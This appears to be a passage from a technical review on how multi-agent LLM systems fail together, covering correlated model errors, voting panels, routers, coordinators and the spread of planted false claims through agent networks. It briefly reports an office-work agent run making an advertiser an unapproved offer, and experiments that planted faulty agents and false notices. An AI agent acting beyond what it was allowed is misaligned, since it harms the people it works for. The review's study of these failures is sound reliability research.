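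Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) ran the most direct test in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*. They grew networks of agents that answered questions or debated together. At each step, one agent sent another a message arguing for a connection, and the receiving agent decided how much communication to allow. Stronger models usually became more central, as a designer would want, but agents told to explain gained more influence than agents told to verify, even when the verifiers ran on the stronger model. A network that develops this way sidelines the agents most likely to catch an error.

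Zhang and Krishnamurthy then held the networks fixed and followed false claims through five rounds of messages. Claims that started with central agents spread faster and further, while those from agents at the edge often did not spread. True claims also spread better from the centre, so concentration helped when the central agents were the reliable ones.

The agents' own choices account for only some of the concentration in this experiment, because the software that introduced agents to each other favoured whichever type already had more communication. Zhang and Krishnamurthy defend this as realistic, since no agent can consider every possible partner.

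Redundancy among the underlying models can also be only apparent. Many systems use a router, a program that decides which model should handle each request. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, studied routers that could choose among eleven models. As the allowed cost per request rose, several routers sent almost everything to the strongest model, GPT-4. A perfect router, given each model's performance in advance and choosing the cheapest of the best, would have sent GPT-4 fewer than 20% of requests. The trained routers had mostly learned to favor expensive models, with little regard to the request. A system with such a router can depend almost entirely on one model even though eleven are available.

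Routers can avoid this collapse. The best configuration of *OrcaRouter* (2026) kept all ten of its models in use, and the most used model handled about 32% of requests. When the developers replaced its scoring method with one that ignored a request's content, the router sent every request to a single model. So whether a router concentrates the work depends a good deal on how well it can distinguish between requests, which designers can influence.

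Tian and colleagues explain that each agent relying on a hub takes the hub's last output as part of its next input, so a single error by the hub can reach all of them in one step. Hammond and colleagues add that a model developer's update could connect or disconnect a vast number of agents at once. Such changes may be hard to see from outside. A review of the network at launch would miss both the spread of errors through a hub and these later changes.

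### What the case must still show

These arguments show that a network with many agents can depend on one component, but not how often this happens or how much it matters. Whether replicas are worth adding depends on how many of their failures have a common cause. If a tenth of each replica's failures do, three replicas still cut the failure rate from 10% to 3.3%, so the redundancy is real. If nearly all of them do, the extra replicas mostly waste money.

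Tunctürk and colleagues treat the voter's failure rate and the common share as assumptions that an analyst varies to see their effect. They suggest estimating the common share from how replicas disagree on new test cases, and the voter's failure rate from a log of its failures.

Gradient Institute acknowledges that monoculture collapse among agents was largely a theoretical concern when its report came out in mid-2025, but thinks evidence for it has since begun to accumulate. Not all of that evidence points to a severe problem. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models and found that the models are similar, but that varying the prompts produces some diversity.

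The evidence for drift is weaker. The experiments show that agents prefer fast or prominent partners and that routers can settle on one model, but none tests whether backups fall out of use over months in a real company's network.

Ordinary test results also can't show whether redundancy is real. *OrchestraBench* points out that the usual benchmarks report only whether the final task succeeded, not which decision went wrong or how far an error spread. A network with three independent checks and a network with one check repeated three times could get the same score. To tell them apart, someone has to record which questions each agent fails and count how often agents fail the same ones.

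## How often do separate agents fail together?

Several research groups have given many models the same questions and recorded which questions each model got wrong. Most of these studies use single answers to test questions, and only a few use agents that work through a task step by step. In all of them, models fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. The findings differ on how much a vote still helps, mainly because some studies compare the vote with an average model and others with the best one.

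### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 349 models on one run by Hugging Face and 71 on Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, it measures how often they picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time, while random choices would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

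Errors matched more often between models from the same company. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs. Upgrading every replica to a more accurate model may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

This makes voting less reliable, but the figure doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at once. Two excellent models could give the same wrong answer every time they are both wrong, even if that happens on very few questions.

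### What nine judges are worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures whether models make errors on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs, was 0.391 on the main set of 1,000 items.

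A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of votes. The average of k independent votes has 1/k of the variance (random scatter) of a single vote. If the votes have an average correlation r, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would reduce the variance by the same amount:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

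For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/r, or about 2.6, so even a hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

The panel of nine judges labelled 72.0% of the items correctly, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two further datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one. New prompt wordings made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

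Disagreement among people explains some of the overlap but not most of it. People disagree about many of these items, so a "wrong" label may be a defensible minority view. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product labels were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every one of them. Most of the 21 added little, but a few really different judges helped. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), by contrast, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made trading calls on shares, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were worth 1.03 votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. If their errors had been independent,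 it would have been right 64.9% of the time.

Using different models usually works better than repeating one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from a typical model were worth 1.08 independent ones, and thirty from different models were still worth only 1.65.

### When every model is wrong

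Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that correlation between pairs is the wrong thing to measure. What matters more is the rate at which every model is wrong on the same question, which Chen calls β. If every answer is wrong, then any rule that picks one of them picks a wrong answer. No vote or router can therefore be right more than 1 − β of the time. (A rule that writes a new answer of its own could in principle do better.)

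Chen assembled 67 models from 21 providers, though not every model completed every test.

| Questions | Models | Best single model | At least one model right | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

The maths row means a perfect rule for choosing among 67 models would still fail on about one problem in twenty. The count is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

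The science row is the best evidence for redundancy in the study, because some model always had the right answer. But with only a few options per question, at least one of 52 models will often pick the right one by luck. Chen tested this by giving models 79 of the same questions without the options and having a panel of five models grade the answers. On 10 of the 79, every model failed. Agents rarely get a list of options that includes the right action, so the free-response figure is probably the better guide to their work.

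Even when choosing the right model for each question could greatly improve accuracy, that gain is also hard to achieve. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained a router to choose among 15 models. It scored 90.6%, against 90.1% for the best single model, achieving about 9% of the possible gain. Three more sophisticated routers achieved none of it. Apparently, the questions contained little information about which model would be right.

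### Why pairs can mislead

The correlation between pairs of agents does not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three agents answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each gets 20 wrong, and each pair is wrong together on 10. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then 0.375, close to the figure for the nine judges, but all three agents could be wrong together on 10 questions or on none.

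| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 10 questions | 0 questions |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| None wrong | 60 | 70 |
| Majority vote right | 90 | 70 |
| At least one agent right | 90 | 100 |

The effective number of votes is 1.71 in both patterns, but the vote does ten points better than a single agent in pattern A and ten points worse in pattern B. Pattern B looks better if we count only the questions on which every agent fails. So anyone who wants to know how a vote will perform has to count the vote's failures directly.

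Estimates based on pairs of AI models tend to understate how often every model in a large group fails at once. Suppose 5% of questions defeat every model, for instance because they contain a trap, and each model independently fails 10% of the rest. Two models then fail together on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1², or about 6% of questions. Ten models all fail on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1¹⁰, which is still about 5%. The correlation between two models' failures is only about 0.31, and many standard statistical models with that correlation would predict that failure by every model becomes ever rarer as the group grows, but here its rate levels off at 5%.

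In the maths results, Chen found that a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, but they did so on 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for pairs, and the gap widened steadily as the group grew. Pairwise correlations would therefore underestimate joint failures much less for a network with three replicas than for a marketplace with dozens of models.

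### The best member or the average one

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

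The 15 models scored about 0.75 on average, and their majority vote beat 11 of them. Someone who had to pick a model without knowing which was best would probably have done better with the vote, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. They blame shared errors, but those can't fully explain why the vote scored below Gemini, the top model. The group also included two models that scored below 0.6, and their votes counted as much as Gemini's.

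There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and not all of those errors came from gaps in legal knowledge. One question depended on a resolution that nobody had given the models, and Manrique and colleagues classify another as ambiguous.

Chen compared the majority vote of each of the 455 possible trios from 15 models with the trio's best member. The vote was on average 10 points less accurate on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. Chen then took six models of similar accuracy and compared a vote among different models with a vote among repeated samples of the best one. With three votes on each side, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. Diversity therefore helps a little among models of similar accuracy, but adding a weak model can easily erase that benefit.

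Changing the voting rule can also improve results. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. They set the number of approvals required according to how bad each kind of mistake was, instead of always using a majority. This cut losses by about 16% overall, and by about 13% even when they treated errors as independent. In the example network, if a wrong lease date is worse than no answer, V could require all three extractors to match. However, one stopped extractor would then block every answer.

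### The Hull experiment

Tunctürk and colleagues, at the University of Hull, tested a vote inside a working network of agents that looks up a chemical and returns its official hazard statements, short codes for dangers such as flammability. One agent finds the chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the codes from the images. The researchers replaced the third agent with three replicas on different models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that a company could run itself.

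They asked each replica ten times about each of nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Three of the 270 calls, all to Gemini, failed with server errors even after retries, leaving 267 usable calls. An answer counted as correct only if its set of codes matched the official record exactly. The voter kept each code that a majority of the available replicas had reported.

| | Failures | Estimated failure rate |
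|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three replicas | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its actual results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of future requests concern substances with more than one hazard statement, which are harder. The ranges show how the estimates change under different assumptions, but they don't include the uncertainty from testing so few substances.

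The replicas failed 37 times between them, and the vote masked 36 of those failures, even though one replica was wrong a third of the time. Voting helps a team that doesn't know which model is weak. A team that had unknowingly chosen Qwen alone would have done much worse, though one that had chosen GPT-5-mini alone would have had no failures.

The only failure under voting occurred in one of the ten runs on acetone, when Gemini's server returned an error and left two replicas. The voter then kept a code only if both replicas reported it. Qwen omitted one code, so the voter dropped it. With three replicas, the other two would have outvoted Qwen. Falling back to two replicas kept the network running but removed its tolerance for a single omission. The researchers' calculation had not included this fallback, and a test in which every replica replies would not have revealed the problem.

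In these results, the voter affected the network's failure rate more than shared causes did. The calculated range for the vote assumes that the voter fails once in 1,000 requests. If it failed on 5% of requests, the network's failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as Gemini's alone. Raising the share of failures with a common cause from zero to the maximum noticeably changed only the upper end of the range, from 6.2% to 7.2%. The effect was small mostly because the method ties shared failures to the best replica's failure rate, and GPT-5-mini hardly ever failed, so these results don't show that shared causes are harmless in general.

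The main weakness is the small number of substances. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others, so the lack of overlap could easily be luck. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of calls, the ranges widened to 0.4–33.5% for the best model and 4.8–40.7% for the vote, far too wide to tell which is better. The experiment also gave all three replicas saved copies of the correct pages, so it didn't test what happens when the first agent fetches the wrong page.

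### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these studies needed someone who knew the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to prove, without knowing the answers, that some errors are shared. The method gives two models a pair of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. One of the claims must be false, so if both models accept both, they share an error.

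Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. These contradictions prove that both models are wrong on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other 4, at least one model may have rejected the true claim. If both did, their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and corrected for their tendency to say yes too often. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The models' self-contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% of these claims were false. Counting contradictions can therefore warn of shared errors, but it estimates their rate poorly and becomes less sensitive as models become more consistent. A low count may mean that two models share few errors, or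 that they rarely contradict themselves.

The paper also explains why buying a second model from another family can disappoint. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both models so that each accepts only 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%. Improving accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than increasing diversity does.

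The measured effect of switching families was smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a claim. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the shared error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the activations, the shared error rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

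They also trained a detector to flag likely shared errors among claims both models accepted. On familiar data, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets, this fell to about 65%. The detector might help a human reviewer decide what to read first, but it isn't good enough to replace the reviewer.

### Agents that act

An agent carrying out a task can fail in more ways than a model answering a multiple-choice question, but it can also notice a mistake and recover. Agents may therefore fail together more or less often than results from single answers suggest.

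Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report the most careful test of agent pairs in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They ran 18,000 short retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and scored the results with fixed code. In a third of the runs, both agents used Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The first agent failed 39.4% of these tasks and the second failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time.

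The first agent handed its work to the second, so one failure could have caused the other. But agents that worked separately on the same task also failed together in about 83% of cases where at least one failed. Replacing the second agent's model with a different one reduced the association between failures, and choosing that model from a different company made no further reliable difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues limited each reply to 160 tokens, so the agents' work was much closer to answering a question than to doing a day's work.

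*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* used a harder task. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote the same missile-interception program in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was a geometric shortcut that agents from several companies took in all three languages.

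Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and the other 47 versions averaged about 173, so voting mostly protected against that one program. When two members of a group shared the geometric fault, the third couldn't outvote them, and many groups failed on the same 419 inputs.

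Newer benchmarks test agents that act at every step. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents repair security flaws in software. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each repaired between 193 and 198 of 250 flaws at least once in four attempts. Together they repaired 226, a real gain over any one of them, but none of them repaired the other 24. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on only two or three flaws. Some flaws are harder than others, and for a network that difficulty is a shared cause of failure like any other.

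*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) found a similar mixture in simulated physical tasks. The best of ten models completed 126 of 157 tasks, and 142 were completed by at least one model. The 15 tasks that no model completed included all eight that involved sitting down, so the shared failures clustered around one missing ability. In *DeltaScience* (2026), the best of 11 agents averaged 61.3 across 65 scientific tasks. Taking the highest score from any agent on each task would raise the average to 69.6.

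These totals overstate the benefit of redundancy because they assume that something picks the successful agent every time. They also don't separate differences between agents from luck. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests office work, the best agent completed 84% of tasks at least once in three runs but only 50% in all three. A second copy of the same agent could therefore complete some tasks that the first failed, if the network could tell which copy had succeeded. But on half of the tasks with mixed results, a failing run did something the agent was not supposed to do, such as making an advertiser an unapproved offer, which a later vote couldn't withdraw.

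*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) collected attempts by 19 coding agents at the same 500 software bugs, which is enough to count how often any group of them fails together. But with only one attempt per agent at each bug, nobody can tell a bug that an agent never fixes from one it fixes half the time. A better experiment would run each agent several times on the same few hundred tasks, from the same starting state, and record whether it succeeded, stopped or produced wrong work that looked finished. It would need that many tasks because all the agents rarely fail on the same one. If this happened on 5% of tasks, a benchmark with 65 tasks would contain about three cases.

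The experiment would then have to run the voting network, with agents that propose an action and vote before anyone carries it out, and compare it with the best single agent given the same budget. It should also change one shared part at a time. The models that Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped in were sometimes weaker as well as different, so they couldn't separate the two effects. The experiment should also separately vary the prompt, the tools and the document store, which almost all of these studies kept the same for every agent.

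## Does a coordinator weaken or protect a network?

The coordinator in a star network may be a single point of failure, but it may also catch the workers' mistakes, and experiments seem to support both views. In a 2024 experiment, networks with an agent in charge lost the least accuracy when another agent went wrong. In a 2026 experiment, a false claim that started with the coordinator spread to the whole network. These results conflict much less than they appear to, because the fault started in a different place in each experiment.

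### A faulty worker under a working judge

The earlier experiment, reported in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used the now outdated models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It included six existing agent networks: two chains, two flat groups whose agents exchanged messages as equals, and two hierarchies in which a top agent received work from several others. One hierarchy, for example, had two debaters and a judge that chose between their answers.

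The researchers made one agent faulty at a time. They either rewrote its instructions so that it did its usual job but slipped in subtle mistakes, or altered its outgoing messages, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. They didn't tell the other agents about the fault. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic questions, translation and judging which of two texts was better.

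Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchies, 10.5 in the flat groups and 23.7 in the chains. The order was the same for both models and both methods. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2%, without explaining the difference, but they are still the smallest of the three.)

In both hierarchies, though, the faulty agent was a worker (a debater in one and a problem solver in the other), and the agent that gave the final answer always worked properly. The experiment therefore shows that a sound agent at the top can limit the damage from a faulty worker, but it doesn't test what happens when the top agent is faulty.

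The hierarchies may also have benefited from redundancy. Huang and colleagues think the hierarchies did well because the top agent could compare several answers to the same subtask. In the chains, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code, so some of the gap between 5.5 and 23.7 points may come from the hierarchies having a second worker. The three averages may also cover different mixes of tasks, because one chain and one flat group did only programming, the task that suffered most.

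A smaller test compared faults in agents that give instructions with faults in agents that carry them out. In a flat group of two, programming accuracy was 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when its assistant was. In a chain, it was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. The faulty instruction-giver did more damage both times, partly because the assistant's role was to follow instructions and it rarely questioned them. But each gap is only seven or eight of 164 problems, and neither network was a hierarchy.

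A network can also get some of this protection without a coordinator. In a chain of three agents, a faulty coder cut programming accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling each agent that it could challenge the messages it received raised accuracy to 70.7%. Adding an inspector that checked and corrected every message raised it to 75.0%. But the whole chain then depends on the inspector, and the experiments didn't include a faulty one.

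### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The most quoted evidence for coordinators probably comes from the December 2025 study of scaling agent systems. Kim and colleagues, writing on Google's research blog in January 2026, described "error amplification" as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and gave a factor of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for networks with a coordinator. A reader could easily conclude that a coordinator stops about three quarters of the errors that would otherwise get through.

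The latest version of the study keeps these numbers but defines them differently. They now measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from logs of the agents' runs. A separate measure, the network's failure rate divided by that of a single agent, is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, and no network can fail more than 100% of them, so the ratio can't exceed 1.9.

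The study's average success rates give these figures:

| Shape | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent | Extra-work factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Mesh | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Star | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Star with links between workers | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Networks with a coordinator failed less often than independent agents, but about as often as one agent alone. The mesh, which has no coordinator, did slightly better than the star. The independent network was a poor test of redundancy because its aggregator only joined the agents' outputs, without taking a vote. The extra-work factor had no clear effect of its own on success after adjusting for other variables, such as coordination overhead.

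The study's results on factual errors are better evidence that checking helps. Networks in which agents or a coordinator checked the work made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Stars were best at avoiding contradictions and keeping track of earlier information, which fits the idea that it helps if one agent sees all the parts.

Whether a coordinator helped overall depended heavily on the task. A coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% on finance questions, where separate workers could look at revenue, costs and the market. It cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2% on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To craft one item, the coordinator might assign one agent to find the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were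 trivial, and the messages used up a limited budget. A coordinator can therefore weaken a network by dividing the work badly, even if it states nothing false.

The researchers also tested weak coordinators with strong workers against strong coordinators with weak workers on web research. The teams with weak coordinators scored two to five points higher, whether the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is a small difference on 100 tasks, and those teams had only one weak model each, while the others had three. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the coordinator always needs the strongest model.

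### How a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how an error moves through a network. They follow a single false claim, such as an outdated notice about where the data is stored, through rounds of messages. The model uses these symbols:

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, meaning that its output states the claim or relies on it.
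- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't. The table of all these values is the matrix A.
- β is the probability that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim makes the reader adopt it too.
- δ is the recovery rate, the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round because it corrects itself, checks a source or forgets.

In each round, agent j passes the claim to agent i with probability βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t). Agent i avoids the claim only if none of the agents it reads passes it on. If those attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

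fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))

where ∏ⱼ means multiplying the terms for all the agents j. The probability that agent i holds the claim in the next round is then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t)

The first term covers the case where the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second covers the case where the agent has just adopted it.

While few agents hold the claim, fᵢ(t) is close to β times the sum of sⱼ(t) over the agents that i reads. For the whole network, this gives

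s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)s(t)

Here s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves that list unchanged. How fast the claim grows depends on ρ(A), the spectral radius of A, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It is roughly the factor by which repeated rounds of message passing multiply the claim, before allowing for β and δ. In the long run, each round multiplies the probabilities by about 1 − δ + βρ(A), so the claim grows if

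βρ(A) > δ

In a star of five agents, where a coordinator exchanges messages with four workers, ρ(A) is the square root of 4, or 2. In a mesh of five agents, where each reads the other four, ρ(A) is 4. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the claim dies out in the star because βρ(A) is 0.2, which is below δ, but spreads in the mesh, where βρ(A) is 0.4. A star can therefore stop an error that would spread through a mesh of equally careful agents.

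Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by having five agents pass around a random code word for five rounds, with 20 trials for each network shape. β was 0.67 and δ was zero in the star, while β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025 in the mesh, so both networks were far above the threshold. But the code word had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to reject it. The researchers also counted all five agents as holding the word for the rest of the trial if they had all repeated it before the last round. Using a meaningless word and counting this way both push the estimated recovery rate towards zero, so these values reflect how agents repeat text more than how often they accept a false claim.

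The growth condition also fails for a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet the code word reached 92% coverage in the chain, because each agent only had to pass it on once. The condition is useful for networks where messages go back and forth, but it would falsely reassure a designer who applied it to a chain.

### Where the error starts

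In another experiment, the researchers added an outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's instructions. When that agent was the first to act, the error spread to every agent in networks built with five of six common software frameworks, and to an average of 89% of agents in the sixth. The networks included chains and meshes as well as stars, and all had an agent assigned to review the work. Removing the coordinator would not by itself stop this kind of error.

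They then changed where the error started in two stars, one built with the LangGraph framework and the other with CrewAI. An error that started at the coordinator reached all the agents in both. One that started at a worker reached 9.7% of the agents in the LangGraph network and 15.9% in the CrewAI network. Workers in a star don't read each other's messages, so a worker's mistake can reach the others only if the coordinator repeats it.

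The two low figures are hard to interpret, and the paper doesn't settle what they mean. Each star had four agents, so a single agent is 25% of the network. An average of 9.7% could mean that the worker with the notice often ignored it, that the coordinator often never called on that worker, or that the percentage counts something other than agents.

How far a mistake spreads also doesn't determine whether the final result is wrong. If a worker reports the wrong revenue figure and the coordinator copies it into the final report, only two agents have adopted the mistake, but the user still gets a wrong report.

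The model doesn't predict that the coordinator will act as a barrier. With the values fitted to the star, its equation gives about 86% coverage within three rounds for a claim that starts with one of four workers. This may be because the model uses the same β for every link, while real workers may trust a coordinator much more than it trusts them. Separate β values for messages to and from the coordinator would be a sensible improvement.

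The experiments fit together fairly well once we consider where the fault occurred. A faulty worker did little damage under a working judge in the 2024 study, and a worker's false claim spread little in the 2026 study. Faulty planners did somewhat more damage than faulty workers in the 2024 study, and a coordinator's false claim reached everyone in the 2026 study. The scaling study let errors arise naturally anywhere in the network, so its averages combine the errors a coordinator stops with those it causes. This may be part of why the star networks did no better overall than a single agent.

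As an illustration, take a star with one coordinator and four workers, in which exactly one agent makes an error and each is equally likely to be the one. With the LangGraph figures, the average spread is

(100% + 4 × 9.7%) / 5 = 27.8%

With the CrewAI figures it is 32.7%. In a mesh where any agent's error reaches everyone, it would be 100%. The star is much better on average, but its worst case is just as bad. In the LangGraph example, the coordinator makes a fifth of the errors but accounts for 72% of the spread.

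The average spread rises to 55% if the coordinator is four times as likely to err as each worker, and falls to 15% if it is a quarter as likely.

Xie and colleagues also looked at when a correction arrives. In a network that develops software, an error had affected an average of 1.0 rounds of work before a correction at step 2, 2.9 rounds before one at step 4, and 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. They interpret this as growing resistance to correction, but their measure counts only the work done before the correction, which would increase with time anyway. The result shows how much work may need redoing, but not whether the agents would refuse to change it. It is still a good reason for a coordinator to check work as it arrives instead of waiting for the finished product.

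### What the coordinator does with a mistake

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a worker's error can stay local if the coordinator compares the workers' results with independent evidence. If the coordinator instead sends one wrong premise to all the workers, the error becomes global. A coordinator can also write an inaccurate summary that erases correct findings, so the network loses the benefit of its replicas even though they may all have done their jobs properly.

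Workers' own accounts are a poor substitute for evidence. Huang and colleagues describe faulty code that agents rejected until someone added a comment saying that the bug had been fixed. Agents in all six networks then accepted the code. A coordinator that sees only a worker's assurance that the tests passed could make the same mistake.

A coordinator may notice a problem without solving it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs, including some of Magentic-One, a network whose coordinator keeps a ledger of progress. The ledger flags when the agents are stuck in a loop. These warnings helped detect problems in 41% of the Magentic-One runs but led to no effective response. In 90% of the runs, the agents had evidence that contradicted the error but didn't use it.

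These figures don't measure how often the coordinator succeeds. All 95 runs ended in a wrong answer or no answer, so the sample excludes every run in which the coordinator caught a mistake and fixed it. The 41% therefore doesn't estimate the detection rate in Banu's formula, which assumes that the coordinator removes every error it detects.

Xie and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and repair when they tested a filter that checks the claims in agents' messages. When they switched off the part that blocks bad messages, the final result was free of the planted error in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no filter.

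Coordinators seem better at dealing with workers that stop. *LabourCrew* (2026), which describes a network that answers questions on labour law, tested a supervisor that keeps one agent's crash from stopping the rest. Isolating crashes this way prevented most of the earlier failures, and retrying the failed agents prevented more. The supervisor also made the network faster, probably because a late crash no longer wasted the work already done. The remaining failures looked more like gaps in the evidence, which a retry can't fill. The network would still need a standby coordinator in case the supervisor itself stops.

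Agents built on better models may be no more willing to correct a coordinator. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to stronger models giving more persuasive reasons, which leads other agents to defer to them more. If this holds generally, newer coordinators will make fewer mistakes, but each mistake will be more likely to spread.

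The scaling study later tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on web research, and a star network beat a single agent by 3, 8 and 14 points respectively.

### When a coordinator is worth having

Adding the coordinator's own errors to Banu's formula shows how reliable a coordinator has to be. In that formula, each of n workers makes an error with probability p, and the coordinator stops a share d of these errors. Suppose the coordinator also spoils the job itself with probability q. If errors are rare, the job fails with probability of about np without the coordinator, and with it about

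q + np(1 − d)

The coordinator therefore makes the job more reliable if

q < npd

Dividing both sides by p gives the limit on the coordinator's error rate as a multiple of one worker's:

| Share of workers' errors the coordinator stops | Limit with four workers | Limit with ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.0 |

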